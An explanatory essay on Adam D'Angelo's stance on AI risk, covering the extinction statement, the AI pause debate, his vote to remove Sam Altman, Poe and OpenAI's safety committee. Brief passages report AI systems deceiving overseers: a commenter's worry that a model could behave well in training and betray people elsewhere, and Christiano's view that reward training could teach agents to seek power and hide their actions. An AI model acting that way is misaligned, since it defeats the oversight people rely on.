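The signatories agreed that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority, as it does pandemics and nuclear war. They didn't have to agree on how likely extinction was, how soon it might happen or what anyone should do about it. Someone who put the chance at 1% could sign, and so could someone who put it at 50%, since even a 1% chance of eight billion deaths amounts to 80 million expected deaths. D'Angelo's signature is good evidence that he didn't think the danger was negligible, but it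 doesn't show much more about his view.

He signed as an OpenAI director, though he could have signed only as the head of Quora. This hardly set him apart from his colleagues, since Altman, chief technology officer Mira Murati and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever also signed.

### The article he recommended

Earlier in 2023, another open letter had called for a six-month moratorium on developing more powerful systems. Altman criticised it for lacking technical nuance about where a pause was needed. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that the new statement omitted the contentious pause, and that many leading figures who had not signed the first letter signed this one.

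On 17 September 2023, D'Angelo shared an X post in which the AI researcher Nora Belrose linked to an article she had written. He called it "a pretty good articulation of the unintended consequences" of trying to pause AI research. The article was almost certainly *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, which is dated 16 September on the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI Pause Debate* page.

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), Belrose argued that a pause would make a catastrophe more likely. Her first reason was about alignment, the work of getting AI systems to try to do what people want. Researchers make progress on it by testing ideas on models and correcting what goes wrong, and during a pause they could test only on GPT-4 or weaker models. She thought the field had been in a similar position before GPT-3 came out in 2020. Alignment researchers had no general system to study then, so they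 worked on theory and toy experiments and, in her view, achieved very little.

Her second reason was that chips would keep improving while the training of new models stood still. She assumed that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, so after a pause of t years it would have grown by a factor of:

2^(t/2.5)

That is 16 after ten years and 256 after twenty. When the pause ended, developers could use all of this at once, and AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to catch its faults in time.

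The same formula gives only about 1.15 for six months. Her argument is therefore a serious objection to a decade-long pause but a weak one to the moratorium in the first letter, unless companies also stockpiled chips while they waited.

Finally, she expected research to move underground or to countries that refused to pause. She thought the researchers who cared least about safety would be the most likely to go.

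Supporters of a pause mostly replied that it should be international. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, backed a pause on large training runs through an agreement among countries and international companies. Such an agreement would deal with research moving abroad if the countries able to build powerful AI joined and complied, but it wouldn't give alignment researchers stronger models to test. Another critic suggested a pause as a stop-gap while governments worked out stronger international rules. Belrose answered that calling a pause a stop-gap didn't mean a global agreement would follow. She also opposed a global pause even if governments could arrange one, because she feared that the power needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

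In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, Belrose put the burden of proof on people who wanted a pause, because governments don't pause most new technologies. In another reply, a reader objected that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. This objection is awkward for D'Angelo in particular, because he had already signed a statement that grouped AI with nuclear war and could hardly treat AI as an ordinary technology.

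### Can he hold both positions?

D'Angelo can consistently sign the extinction statement and object to a pause, because the statement was about how serious the danger is, not how to reduce it. Belrose's article argued against a pause because she thought it would increase the danger. D'Angelo's post fits this reading, since he described a pause as something people try "in the hope of reducing risk" and objected to its side effects. Altman also signed the statement after criticising the letter that asked for a moratorium.

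Holding both positions was also convenient for D'Angelo, because neither required OpenAI or Quora to do anything differently. He didn't say in the post what he would do about the risk instead.

A person could oppose a pause without being as optimistic about alignment as Belrose was. She called neural networks "white boxes" because developers can read and change every number inside them. Training adjusts those numbers step by step to improve performance, and she thought it would almost surely weaken any secret plan to harm people. A commenter replied that a model might behave well in training and betray people elsewhere, and that researchers couldn't reliably tell it from a model that behaves well everywhere. D'Angelo praised her account of what a pause would do, but that is not enough to conclude that he shared her confidence about training.

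After the board removed Altman in November 2023, users of LessWrong, a forum with many members who worry about AI risk, tried to work out where the directors stood. One user thought D'Angelo seemed largely unconcerned about AI risk, judging from his posts, and was surprised to find him on the board, but admitted that this might be a misreading based on "vibes". Others pointed to his signature, and another noted that he sat on the board of Asana, whose co-founder Dustin Moskovitz funds AI safety work.

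The signature is the best of these pieces of evidence. His August posts about AGI were excited, but someone who expects the most important event in history can also be afraid of it. The Asana connection is weak evidence because he joined that board long before AI safety was a prominent cause.

### What he has said about the mission

In his known remarks, D'Angelo says very little about what it would mean for AGI to benefit all of humanity. In its notes to the 2025 interview, South Park Commons mentions his "early conviction in OpenAI", which is easy to believe because he joined the board more than four years before ChatGPT. But he could have been convinced that OpenAI's research would succeed without having a firm view on who should benefit from it or how cautious the company should be. His hope that Poe's payments to creators would spread access to AI is closer to the mission, though he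 was promoting Poe when he wrote about it.

In November 2023, the directors had to decide what the mission required. Sutskever described the argument in a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) on 1 October 2025, for Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. He said OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, which they thought would be inconsistent with the mission. Helen Toner, a director and AI policy expert at Georgetown University, replied that letting it be destroyed could be consistent with the mission. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that the situation in November 2023 wasn't one of them.

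In a way, Toner's position follows from OpenAI's charter, because the mission is to benefit humanity and the company is only a means to that. But destroying OpenAI might have made AI more dangerous if rivals less concerned about safety had hired its staff. D'Angelo stayed on as a director when Altman came back, which suggests he preferred to keep OpenAI going. Alternatively, he may have stayed because the old board had lost and he wanted to keep what influence he could.

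### The vote to remove Altman

Four of the board's six members voted to remove Altman: Sutskever, D'Angelo, Toner and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. The other two members were Altman himself and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If D'Angelo had sided with them, the board would have split three to three.

The board said in its announcement that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (Hetzner, 2024) reports Toner's claim, made six months later, that Altman had withheld information for years and sometimes lied outright. She said that the board had learned on Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that all four directors had concluded they couldn't believe what Altman told them. She denied that a technical advance had frightened them. Her account is the closest thing to a public explanation of D'Angelo's vote,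 but she had lost her own board seat over the affair.

In his deposition, Sutskever said that before the vote he had told the independent directors (D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley) about his concerns, and that one or all of them had asked him to collect supporting screenshots. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, but he wasn't certain. He then wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. He sent it to the three directors by disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He kept it from Altman, who he thought would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

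If Sutskever remembered correctly, D'Angelo helped to build the case for removing Altman. Asking for documents was sensible, because a director shouldn't remove a chief executive on the basis of a conversation alone. But most of the screenshots in the documents came from Murati, and Sutskever admitted that he hadn't checked several of her claims with the people involved. He also called the process rushed and the board inexperienced. The charge of inexperience applies less obviously to D'Angelo, who had been an OpenAI director for five years and an Asana director for almost fifteen.

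One allegation in the memo was about safety procedures for GPT-4 Turbo. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about what Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, thought about the deployment safety board, which reviewed models before release. Under questioning, Sutskever said he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for OpenAI's new board, concluded in March 2024 that it resulted from a loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Still, trust and safety are connected, because part-time directors depend on the chief executive to tell them about risks. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in 2026, McCauley testified about growing doubts over whether the nonprofit board was really overseeing the business. Piedmont Exedra reported her view that the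 stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Toner also cited Altman's resistance to oversight, according to Newsday.

D'Angelo's vote is therefore fairly good evidence that he thought the board needed honest information from its chief executive, but much weaker evidence that he was worried about what OpenAI was building. A director of a company that had nothing to do with AI might have voted the same way.

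Altman remembered the affair very differently. Quartz (2026) reported his testimony that the firing was an "incredible betrayal" and that the board had given him little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. D'Angelo could have helped settle the matter, but Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) doesn't name him among the witnesses. Its list is incomplete, so he may still have testified. The verdict didn't settle the matter either, because the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

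### Did Poe give him a motive?

Critics suspected that D'Angelo wanted to hurt a competitor. On 6 November 2023 OpenAI announced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users could customise and share, and said it planned to pay the people who made popular ones. Poe had started paying the creators of its bots twelve days earlier. The board removed Altman eleven days after OpenAI's announcement.

D'Angelo had a conflict of interest because he ran a company that bought OpenAI's models and competed with its consumer products, and as a director he could learn about OpenAI's plans. Other directors would have had good reason to ask him to leave the room when those products came up. Whether he ever did so isn't public.

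But D'Angelo's conflict of interest over Poe is a poor explanation of the vote. Toner said in an interview that the board was already seriously discussing firing Altman around the time of a dispute over a paper she had published in October, so the discussions probably began before OpenAI announced GPTs. The complaints came from Sutskever and Murati, who had no obvious reason to help Poe, and three other directors voted the same way as D'Angelo. Removing Altman also wouldn't have stopped OpenAI from selling GPTs. Poe needed OpenAI's models, so a collapse at OpenAI would have hurt it badly.

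D'Angelo could have known about GPTs before the public did, and a rivalry can affect someone's judgment without their noticing, so a small influence on his vote is hard to rule out. But the other three votes are hard to explain unless the directors had a serious complaint about Altman unrelated to Poe.

### The safety committee and Christiano's statement

After leaving the board, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that self-governance couldn't reliably withstand the pressure of profit, Hetzner reported. D'Angelo stayed on the board and kept trying to govern OpenAI.

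In August 2024 OpenAI (2024) named D'Angelo to its Safety and Security Committee. The committee also included Altman, the chief executive whose work it was supposed to check. According to Inside Philanthropy, D'Angelo was still a member in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation named only Kolter among the existing members when it announced in September 2026 that Paul Christiano was joining, but D'Angelo probably still has his seat.

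In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, published on the day of the announcement, Christiano (2026) estimated a 4% chance of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI within a year, and a 15% chance within three years. He called these subjective beliefs, not the output of a model. The estimates imply that the yearly risk rises from 4% in the first year to roughly 6% in the next two, because if the first year passes safely, the chance of a catastrophe in the following two years is 1 − 0.85/0.96, or about 11.5%.

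He gave two main reasons. The first was that AI may soon be able to do all the work of AI researchers, and he thought progress could then become extremely fast. The second was that developers train AI agents to get as much reward as they can, which could teach the agents to seek power and hide what they have done. He thought recent incidents suggested this was more than theoretical. His account of training is far more pessimistic than Belrose's. He wrote that if developers built superintelligent AI without more robust alignment, humanity would permanently lose control of it and "most people could die". He didn't think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make the risk acceptable, and he wanted companies to slow down where necessary.

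D'Angelo doesn't seem to have published anything comparable to Christiano's statement, although he sat on the committee for at least two years. Confidentiality can't fully explain this, because Christiano gave numbers and criticised the whole industry without disclosing anything about OpenAI's unreleased models, and the OpenAI Foundation welcomed him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards were adequate. Speaking publicly would still be harder for D'Angelo, who has attended years of private meetings. Christiano wrote as he was joining, before he had received any confidential briefings as a director, and he has no vote on the board of the company that sells the products.

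Christiano wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the committee's other members took these issues. If D'Angelo is still one of them, that is weak evidence that he talks about risk more in private than in public, though Christiano, as a new member, had good reason to be polite about his colleagues.
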